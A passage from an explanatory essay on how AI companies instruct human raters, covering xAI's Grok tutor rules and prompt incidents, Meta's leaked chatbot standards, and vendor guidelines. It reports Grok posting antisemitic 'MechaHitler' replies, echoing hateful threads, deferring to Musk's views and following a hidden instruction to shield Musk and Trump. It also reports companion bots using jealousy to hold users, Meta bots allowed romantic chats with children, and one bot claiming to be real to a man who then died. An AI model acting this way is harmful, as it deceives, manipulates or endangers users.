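| Whether racism can affect white people | Answer with "a hard yes"; an answer about racism's impact on marginalized groups was a violation |
| The US "border crisis" | Add context about public criticism of the government's efforts |
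| Disney's "diversity quota" | An answer that said it "could be beneficial in creating meaningful representation" was a violation |

### Conduct and viewpoint

Some of these instructions describe conduct. A tutor can apply the rule against moralizing to a lecture on patriotism as easily as to one on recycling. xAI's objections to the Disney answer were also mainly about conduct. The answer discussed characters and storytelling when the question was about Disney's workforce, and it included both an opinion and a claim to have none. The preferred answer on nuclear war would satisfy most people, whatever their politics.

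The "hard yes" instead prescribes the conclusion. That answer is easy to defend if racism means racial prejudice, but some scholars use a narrower definition that also requires social power. A tutor who knew of this dispute would still have to reward the firm answer. The instruction on the border likewise specifies which side's complaints Grok should add.

The rule on topics to avoid is partly about conduct, because it concerns raising a subject unprompted. But xAI also chose the subjects, and those listed by Business Insider are mostly concerns of the left. Business Insider reports no matching rule for subjects that conservatives tend to raise.

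Suppose a user asks why so many children near the highway in their city have asthma, and Grok answers: "Exhaust fumes irritate children's lungs. In the 1960s, the city routed the highway through a Black neighborhood because the residents had too little power to stop it. Anyone who drives on it should be ashamed."

| Instruction | How a tutor might apply it |
|---|---|
| "Do not moralize, preach, or judge" | Mark down the sentence about shame |
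| Avoid racism unless the user raises it | Mark down the sentence about the route, or accept it because it explains why these children breathe the fumes |
| "Do not follow popular narratives uncritically" | Check the claim about the route, or dismiss it as a familiar story |
| "Be unbiased" | Mark down the sentence about the route as political, or mark down an answer that leaves it out |
| Look for "woke ideology" | Flag the sentence about the route, which fits xAI's definition even if it is true |

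Tutors would probably agree about the sentence on shame but disagree about the history. Most would probably prefer a shorter answer that mentioned only the fumes, and xAI couldn't tell from the label whether they objected to the lecture or to the history. After enough such comparisons, Grok could learn to leave out relevant facts about race. xAI could reduce that risk with a sample answer that included the history without the lecture.

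OpenAI had told its raters to reward answers that described several viewpoints on "culture war" topics. xAI's tutors had to decide whether those viewpoints had merit, which required more knowledge and left more room for their own politics.

### Political neutrality

In late 2024 xAI started a project on what it called "political neutrality". According to Business Insider, workers had to challenge Grok with questions about subjects such as feminism, socialism and gender identity, then adjust its answers. They also had to train it to watch for creeping political correctness, such as using the term "LGBTQ+" unprompted. The project also aimed to make Grok more open to unproven ideas that people might dismiss as conspiracy theories.

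There is a reasonable case for correcting in one direction, since tests of ChatGPT in 2023 often found that its answers leaned left, and a chatbot trained on similar text might lean the same way. But tutors making this kind of correction need a way to tell when to stop. If Grok sided with the left on 60% of contested questions, tutors looking only for left-wing bias would still find examples after the share fell to 50%, or even 40%. xAI could have checked for this by asking matching questions about the left and the right, but Business Insider's sources describe no such test.

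Neutrality can also conflict with truth-seeking. An answer that treats the moon landing as an open question misrepresents the evidence, though it may seem neutral. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, suggested another standard when he told Wired that models should adapt to the user and lean slightly toward Donald Trump "because he won the popular vote". That would make popularity a reason for an answer, which fits poorly with xAI's rule about popular narratives.

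Four workers told Business Insider that xAI's training methods seemed to heavily favor right-wing beliefs. One described the goal as "the MAGA version of ChatGPT" and thought the training process was designed to filter out left-leaning tutors. These are the workers' impressions rather than quotations from xAI's documents. Another employee, who had worked elsewhere in the industry, found the political focus fairly ordinary and called the job "very normal work". xAI did not respond to the publication's questions.

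Political material in a task isn't always evidence of a political aim. Project Aurora was meant to improve Grok's handling of images. Tutors looked at eight images per prompt and picked at least two that best matched it. The images included Trump as Superman striking down Kamala Harris, and the examples in the training document included George Soros in hell. xAI told workers that the images were based on requests from users of X, Musk's social network. A tutor who picks the best picture of Trump as Superman teaches the model to follow the prompt, whatever the tutor thinks of Trump. But the choice of examples can suggest to tutors what their employer finds normal.

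Brent Mittelstadt, a data ethicist at Oxford, told Business Insider that xAI seemed to be the biggest AI company actively trying to take a political stance. He added that outsiders know little about how OpenAI or Meta train their chatbots on such issues, so the comparison is uncertain.

### From ratings to prompts

The tutors' work did not give Musk the chatbot he wanted. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports that he was still accusing Grok of "parroting legacy media" in June 2025. xAI could also change Grok's answers faster by editing its system prompt, the instructions a model reads before a user's messages, because this doesn't require retraining the model.

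In February 2025, users who asked Grok to show its reasoning about who spread the most misinformation found an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Trump did. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI and said xAI removed the instruction as soon as users pointed it out. In May, Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and taxes. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt. It promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub and to stop employees from changing them without review.

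Over the July 4 weekend, xAI added lines to the published prompt that told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated. Some users complained of a shift to the right (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*). On July 8, the version of Grok that replies to posts on X made antisemitic comments about Jewish surnames, recommended Hitler as the person to deal with "anti-white hate" and called itself "MechaHitler".

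xAI blamed three lines other than the published ones that many people suspected. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update on the night of July 7 had restored old instructions, which stayed in use for 16 hours. The three lines said that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", that it should reflect a post's tone and context, and that it should reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, they led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to copy hateful language from the thread it was answering.

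On a site where people post hate speech, the instruction about tone calls for Grok to match that speech, as well as to answer a joke with a joke. Whoever wrote it may have had only the jokes in mind.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out in his running notes on xAI that the line about offending people had never appeared in the published prompts. He recommended that xAI update its public collection automatically whenever it changed a prompt. Anyone who read the published prompts before July 8 would have known about the "politically incorrect" line but not the lines xAI later blamed.

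Willison also quotes Ian Bicking, another programmer, who doubted that the prompt fully explained the behavior because a small prompt change wouldn't make other companies' models praise Nazis. The prompt could have triggered the behavior while earlier training failed to prevent it. Tutors who consistently marked down moralizing might have weakened Grok's tendency to object to hateful posts, but there is no direct evidence of this. Researchers could give other models the same three lines and the same threads to see whether they behaved as badly. Tracing the problem to tutors' ratings would require data that xAI has not released.

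### Speed, visibility and reversibility

| | System prompt | Rater guidance |
|---|---|---|
| When a change takes effect | In the next reply | After raters have applied it and engineers have retrained the model |
| Who can read it | Users, if the company publishes it or they get the model to reveal it | Raters and the company, unless someone leaks it |
| How to undo a change | Delete the line | Replace or outweigh the old labels, then retrain |
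| How to find a faulty line | Remove lines one at a time and repeat the same requests | Collect ratings without the line and train another model |

Prompts are risky because changes to them take effect quickly. In February, one employee could change what Grok told every user without asking anyone. A bad line in a rater guideline affects Grok only after many tutors have applied it and the model has gone through a round of training, so the company has more chances to notice it. AI feedback, which CBS News mentions as an alternative to human reviewers, speeds up the rating, but engineers still have to train the model on the results.

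Prompts are easier to investigate than the tutors' training document. xAI found the three lines within days by running ablations, that is, removing parts of the prompt and checking whether the behavior changed. Deleting a sentence from the training document would not change a model that had already been trained.

Users can also see a system prompt more easily than the tutors' document. After the February incident, Babuschkin wrote that xAI deliberately left its system prompts unprotected so that users could see "what it is we're asking Grok to do". xAI did not do the same for the tutors' document, which the public knows about only because Business Insider obtained it. Not all the prompts were public either. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports that Grok's website accidentally revealed several, including one that instructed a persona to convince users that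 a secret cabal controls the world. That instruction is hard to reconcile with truth-seeking, even if users chose the persona for fun.

The deleted line still affected the newer Grok 4, which searched the web when users asked for its surname and found the "MechaHitler" posts. When users asked for its opinion on controversial subjects, it sometimes searched for what Musk had said. xAI explained that the model reasoned it had no opinions of its own, then looked for the company's position in order to match it.

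On July 15, xAI changed the prompt again, telling Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to base its answers on independent analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that xAI also intended to change the model itself so that it would stop searching for Musk's views. A prompt can discourage these searches in the meantime, but the model may still make them if someone removes the instruction.

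xAI did not abandon the wording that had attracted attention in early July. In its revised prompt, Grok could still make politically incorrect claims, but they now needed "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". It could also ignore a user's attempt to force a partisan answer. These are more precise rules than "be unbiased", and the public can read them. The Decoder notes that xAI still disclosed little about its training data or alignment methods.

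### Sexual material

xAI also changed what its tutors rated. In early 2026, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin reported in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, an article for The Washington Post, that xAI had originally advised people on several teams to skip sexual and other sensitive material. The company wanted to avoid teaching Grok to produce it. In spring 2025, tutors received a waiver warning that their work would expose them to disturbing content, including sexual content. By that summer, the advice to skip such material had changed, and someone who worked on the image generator was told that labeling AI-made nudes was fine.

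A weakness of the old rule was that if tutors skipped every sexual request, the model got no examples of how to refuse one, as well as none of how to make such material. Under the new rule, the effect depended on what tutors rewarded. A tutor could mark down an image that undressed a real person, or rate it only on whether it looked realistic and matched the request. The article doesn't describe the criteria. The person who worked on the image generator often saw requests to "undress" someone and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time.

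In December 2025, xAI built its image-editing tools into X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in the 11 days it studied after the launch, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. Tutors' labels may have contributed, but so might weak filters, easy access for anyone with an X account, and a safety team of only two or three people for most of 2025. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok and that it would refuse to produce anything illegal.

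Siddiqui and colleagues also describe pressure to increase "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spent talking to Grok. xAI prompted Grok's companion characters to use jealousy and affection to hold a user's attention. Ouyang and colleagues had warned in 2022 that a customer's interest in keeping people on its site could conflict with those people's interests, and at xAI the developer itself had the same interest as such a customer.

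### Layoffs and specialists

In September 2025, xAI laid off at least 500 people from its data annotation team, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators* (2025), which cites Business Insider. The company told them it was reducing its team of generalist tutors. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) reports that xAI recruited accountants, finance experts, scientists and comedians from the start of 2026, and contrasts this with rivals' heavy reliance on contractors from outside firms.

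A specialist such as an accountant can catch an error in Grok's calculation of a tax deduction that a generalist might miss. But knowing tax law doesn't help anyone decide whether an answer about racism is biased, which is the kind of problem the 2025 document addresses. The reports on the layoffs don't establish whether the remaining tutors still used the ten principles.

xAI also looked for specialist data among its own staff. Before the April tax deadline, it offered employees $420 for their tax returns, and Bloomberg's *XAI Fails to Pay Staff $420 for Giving Their Tax Returns* (2026) found two months later that it hadn't paid them. In June, xAI paused hiring for specialists and put a SpaceX engineer in charge of the team, which still had hundreds of experts.

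After the scandal over sexualized images, Musk said Grok should have a "moral constitution". Business Today (2026) reports that critics asked who would define its morality and how anyone would enforce it across cultures. Sparrow's developers had raised a similar question about who controls the rules.

In August 2026 Musk described another way to give Grok values. Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (2026) reports that he told SpaceX employees the company would train Grok on its internal data, including their contributions, and called the employees the AI's "parents". He expected Grok to inherit their ideas and beliefs and thought this would be good, according to *马斯克确认准备使用员工数据训练Grok AI* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. It was unclear which data the company would use or how. Most engineering documents and work messages probably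 reveal little about employees' moral beliefs, though they could teach Grok a great deal about building rockets.

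## Meta's chatbot standards and data vendors' documents leaked in 2025

xAI's training document mostly told tutors which answers to reward. Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which Reuters obtained in August 2025, told staff and contractors which answers they could let pass. According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carries the Reuters report, the standards were more than 200 pages long. They covered Meta's AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved them, as had its chief ethicist.

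### Prompts, verdicts and reasons

In *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (Hendrix, 2025), the Reuters reporter who obtained the standards describes their format. An entry could contain a sample prompt, an acceptable answer and the reason for accepting it. For images, Meta sometimes put an acceptable picture next to an unacceptable one. If a user asked for a picture of Taylor Swift topless and covering herself with her hands, Meta AI could refuse by showing her holding an enormous fish instead.

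| Subject | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Children | "Romantic or sensual" conversation; praise for a child's attractiveness | Describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable |
| Protected groups | A paragraph arguing that Black people are "dumber than white people" | Hate speech in general |
| False claims | An article alleging that a living British royal has chlamydia, with a disclaimer that this is untrue | The same article without the disclaimer |
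| Violent images | Adults, including old people, being punched or kicked | Death or gore |

In one entry, a user claims to be eight years old and describes undressing, and Meta's standards accept a reply that praises the child's body in romantic language. Horwitz calls the wording "crystal clear", and Meta explained why it judged the reply acceptable, so a contractor could hardly have misread the entry.

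Meta's standards allowed the paragraph about Black people because they exempted statements that "demean people on the basis of their protected characteristics" from the ban on hate speech. Jackson (2025) explains in *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* that Meta allowed demeaning statements but not dehumanizing ones. A contractor therefore had to accept a claim that a group was stupid and reject one that its members were less than human. OpenAI had told ChatGPT's raters in 2022 that the assistant shouldn't judge a group as good or bad, so those raters would probably have marked down both claims.

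### Permitted and preferred answers

Meta wrote in the standards that acceptable answers weren't necessarily "ideal or even preferable". Horwitz explains that an acceptable answer might be unfortunate but not bad enough for Meta to adjust the model.

The standards also prohibited definitive financial advice with wording such as "I recommend". Suppose a user asks whether to put all their savings into one company's shares:

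| Answer | Under the standards | In a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| "I recommend buying now." | Unacceptable | Worst |
| "Lots of people are buying, and the price has doubled this year." | Acceptable | Middle |
| "If that company fails, you could lose everything. Spreading the money out would lower the risk." | Acceptable | Best |

A contractor who only marks answers as acceptable or unacceptable gives the last two the same label. If Meta trained a model only on those labels, the model would learn to avoid "I recommend" but wouldn't learn to warn about the risk. Meta would need another way to choose between the two acceptable answers, such as comparisons by raters or ratings from users. Users' ratings can be a very poor guide, as OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o's flattery showed.

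A permission can affect a model's behavior even if nobody rewards the permitted answer. According to Horwitz, Meta designed its companion chatbots to flirt. If contractors mark flirting with a child as acceptable, their labels give engineers no reason to stop the model from flirting with children as it does with adults.

Guidelines for contractors consist mostly of borderline cases, because contractors don't need examples of clearly acceptable requests. They do need examples for images of children fighting, where Meta accepted a boy punching a girl in the face but not one girl impaling another. People outside the company see pages of unpleasant material that Meta has approved, and may take it for a description of what Meta wants.

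That explains some of the reaction to the violent images, but it's a poor defense of the passages on children. Meta could have banned all romantic conversation with children, which would also have been an easier rule for contractors to apply. And users see the answers a company permits, even if it would have preferred better ones. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters that a company letting a user post troubling material is different from the company producing it. Meta seems to have recognized this difference in other cases. Horwitz thinks a user could post a sexualized picture of Swift that Meta AI was not allowed to generate.

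### Meta's response and the inquiries

Meta confirmed the document was authentic. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which he said prohibited sexualizing children. If so, Meta had given contractors detailed examples that contradicted its own policy, and they would naturally have followed the examples.

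Stone also acknowledged that Meta's enforcement had been inconsistent. He said the company had not revised other passages that Reuters had asked about. Meta didn't comment on the examples about race and the British royal, and it declined to provide the updated document.

Business Insider obtained the guidelines contractors used after the change. Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots* reports that the guidelines prohibited romantic roleplay if the user was a minor or asked the chatbot to play one. They also prohibited anything that "enables, encourages, or endorses" child sexual abuse, though a chatbot could still discuss abuse as a subject. These rules are clearer than the old ones because contractors no longer have to decide whether a compliment to a child is romantic or sexual, but they still have to work out whether a user is a minor.

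In his *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots*, Senator Edward Markey called it "inexplicable" that the passages had ever been in the document and again urged Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots altogether. Particle.news' *Meta Confirms AI Guidelines Letting Chatbots Flirt With Children* reports that US senators also demanded the full revised policy. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into companion chatbots from several companies, including Meta, Alphabet, Snap, OpenAI and xAI.

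Concern about the chatbots had also come from inside Meta, so the approval of the standards doesn't show that everyone senior there was comfortable with the products' direction. A later news story carried by LexisNexis quotes Nick Clegg, formerly one of the company's top executives, who worried that sexual interactions might become teenagers' main use of AI companions. He asked whether that was "really what we want these products to be known for" and predicted a backlash.

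### Documents from Scale AI and Surge AI

Meta's chatbot standards came from an AI company, but other guidance became public in 2025 because data vendors had left it in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Business Insider found Scale AI's project documents for Meta, Google and xAI this way. The Meta documents included recordings of good and bad speech, which gave contractors a standard for how expressive Meta's AI should sound. Scale began restricting access after the report.

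Surge AI, whose clients include Google and OpenAI, made the same mistake with an 83-page document called "Updated Safety Guidance". Blum (2025), in *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public*, an article for the magazine Inc., describes its rules on subjects such as violence, hate speech and medical advice. Many depended on small differences in a request:

| Request | What the chatbot should do |
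|---|---|
| "How do I break into an office building?" | Refuse |
| "How do people break into office buildings?" | Explain in general terms, such as looking for unsecured entrances |
| Instructions for making a 3D gun | Refuse |
| How manufacturers make guns | Explain |
| An essay about gay people pushing an "agenda" | Refuse |
| A good joke about gay people | Tell one that isn't insulting |

Surge explained some of these verdicts. It said the user who asked for a joke might want harmless humor, such as a joke about straight and gay French fries. Surge allowed no exceptions for medical advice and required the chatbot to tell the user to consult a healthcare professional.

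According to the document's introduction, most of the changes let chatbots do more than before. The document told raters that if they marked something unsafe but personally thought it was fine, they might be "misreading the rules or overthinking it". This suggests that raters had been applying the previous rules too strictly. Raters who followed this advice would be checking their reading of the rules against their own opinions, which works only if those opinions resemble the client's.

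Another line in the document shows how easily outsiders can misread a labeling rule. Surge told raters to mark claims about AI taking over the world as "Unrelated to Safety", not as a dangerous content violation. This rule only covers how to classify a statement in a conversation, and someone who thinks an AI takeover likely could still agree that a chatbot does no harm by discussing it. Blum took the rule to mean that Surge saw no cause for concern about superintelligent AI, and Thomas le Bonniec, who studies digital labor, saw "techno-solutionist" thinking in it.

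Surge took the document down and said it was several years old and "purely for our internal research". But Surge had last updated it in July 2024, about a year before Inc. found it, and Blum describes it as guidance for contract workers. It isn't clear whether any client's model was trained on ratings based on it.

### From client to rater

An instruction can change several times before it reaches a rater. Surge's pair of questions about office buildings is a useful example. No public record follows it through every stage, but other projects show what the stages are.

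Suppose an AI company wants its model to refuse to help burglars but still discuss burglary. It sends this aim to a vendor, which writes guidance for its raters. The vendor might turn the aim into Surge's rule that "how do I" gets a refusal and "how do people" gets a general answer. This rule is easy to apply, but a security guard who asks "How could I get into my own building?" gets a refusal, and a burglar can get an answer by asking how people do it. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) acknowledges that vendors may keep detailed notes of their own in addition to the client's guidelines, so it recommends that the client's project managers check these notes for accuracy.

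A data vendor may add rules without its client's knowledge. In July 2025, Business Insider reported on a Surge spreadsheet of websites that raters working on Anthropic's models could or couldn't use. beSpacific's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic's AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that Surge had made it "without our involvement" and that Anthropic had not known it existed. The list approved Harvard University and the *New England Journal of Medicine* but banned *The New York Times* and Reddit. Surge declined to comment on who had made the list. Surge may have wanted to avoid copyright disputes, but banning Reddit would also have kept raters from using many first-hand accounts of experiences such as recovering from surgery.

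Next, the vendor tests its raters. *Safe RLHF* (2023), a research project that collected separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, required raters to match at least 90% of the researchers' answers. Suppose a test has 50 questions, and five ask how "people" commit a crime. A candidate who refuses all five but gets the rest right scores 90% and passes without having learned the distinction.

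In the *Safe RLHF* project, the vendor's quality team reviewed each batch of ratings, and then the researchers did. A vendor's reviewer who thinks any answer about burglary is risky might send back ratings that favored a general explanation. Raters would soon learn to prefer refusals, whatever the guideline said. The researchers could notice this only if they looked at enough of these questions.

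Raters have little reason to object. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), a field study of companies that label images, found at least two layers of control above the raters at every company. People who were asked what quality meant said, in various ways, that it meant doing what the client expected. In this example, raters know the client's expectations only through the vendor's rule, the test and the reviewer's corrections.

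Information can also pass from vendors back to their clients. The *Safe RLHF* researchers learned from talking to their vendor's team that raters might struggle to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. GlobalLogic's raters, by contrast, learned of Google's new rule against skipping tasks only after it had been decided.

### Reasons for secrecy

One of the two main reasons companies keep these documents private is competition. Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) reports that Scale accused a former employee of taking more than 100 confidential documents to a competitor, Mercor. Scale alleged that Mercor wanted to avoid the time and cost of developing its own strategies. But the documents included strategies for dealing with a large customer, which are more commercially sensitive than a rule for raters about jokes. The case shows that vendors value their documents,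 but it's weak evidence that publishing rater guidelines would hurt vendors.

The other reason is misuse. OpenAI also gave this reason in 2023 for publishing only part of its guidelines. A reader of Surge's guidance would have known to ask how "people" break into buildings, but the answer it permitted was too general to be much help in a burglary.

A company can publish its instructions to raters without publishing the conversations they judge, which there are good privacy reasons to protect. *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) reports that contractors reviewing chats with Meta's AI saw personal details, including users' real names. Meta hired reviewers through Alignerr and Outlier, which belongs to Scale.

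Critics object that outsiders can't challenge a rule they can't see. Meta's passages on children are strong evidence for this. Lawyers, policy staff, engineers and an ethicist had approved them, and Meta removed them only after a reporter asked about them. Willison (2025) found Meta's decision to keep the document confidential understandable but frustrating, because such documents are among the best descriptions of how these systems should behave.

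Companies could publish their rules and the reasons for them while withholding examples that would help someone get around the rules. Meta could have safely published its rule on romantic conversations with children, and the public reaction would probably have forced the company to change it much sooner.

### Disclosure and the law

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose. One of the 100 criteria is whether a company reveals the instructions it gives people who produce training data. It belongs to a group of 12 on how companies acquire data, while another group covers how models are supposed to behave:

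| Company | Data acquisition | Model behavior |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| Google | 33% | 75% |
| Meta | 33% | 75% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 100% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 75% |
| xAI | 0% | 75% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 67% |

Most of these companies were much more open about how their models should behave than about the data used to train them. Meta scored zero for disclosing instructions in Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*. It scored 75% for model behavior, but the index measures whether a company publishes rules, not whether its contractors work from the same ones. IBM met every criterion on data, though it doesn't run a consumer chatbot on Meta's scale.

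Three AI laws in California and the EU require disclosures, but none requires a company to publish its rater guidelines. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including the types of labels, but not the instructions that produced those labels. Meta has published a statement that covers much the same points and lists "human ratings" among the possible labels, without explaining what raters were supposed to reward. California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. The EU's AI Act requires a public summary of training content and more detailed documentation for regulators.

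Horwitz mentions state laws requiring companion chatbots to disclose that they aren't human. He had also reported on a Meta chatbot that told a cognitively impaired man it was real and invited him to an address in New York. The man fell on his way there and died of his injuries. A disclosure law can make it illegal for a chatbot to claim to be human, but it doesn't reveal what answers contractors had been told to accept. The FTC can demand internal documents in an inquiry, but it doesn't normally publish them.
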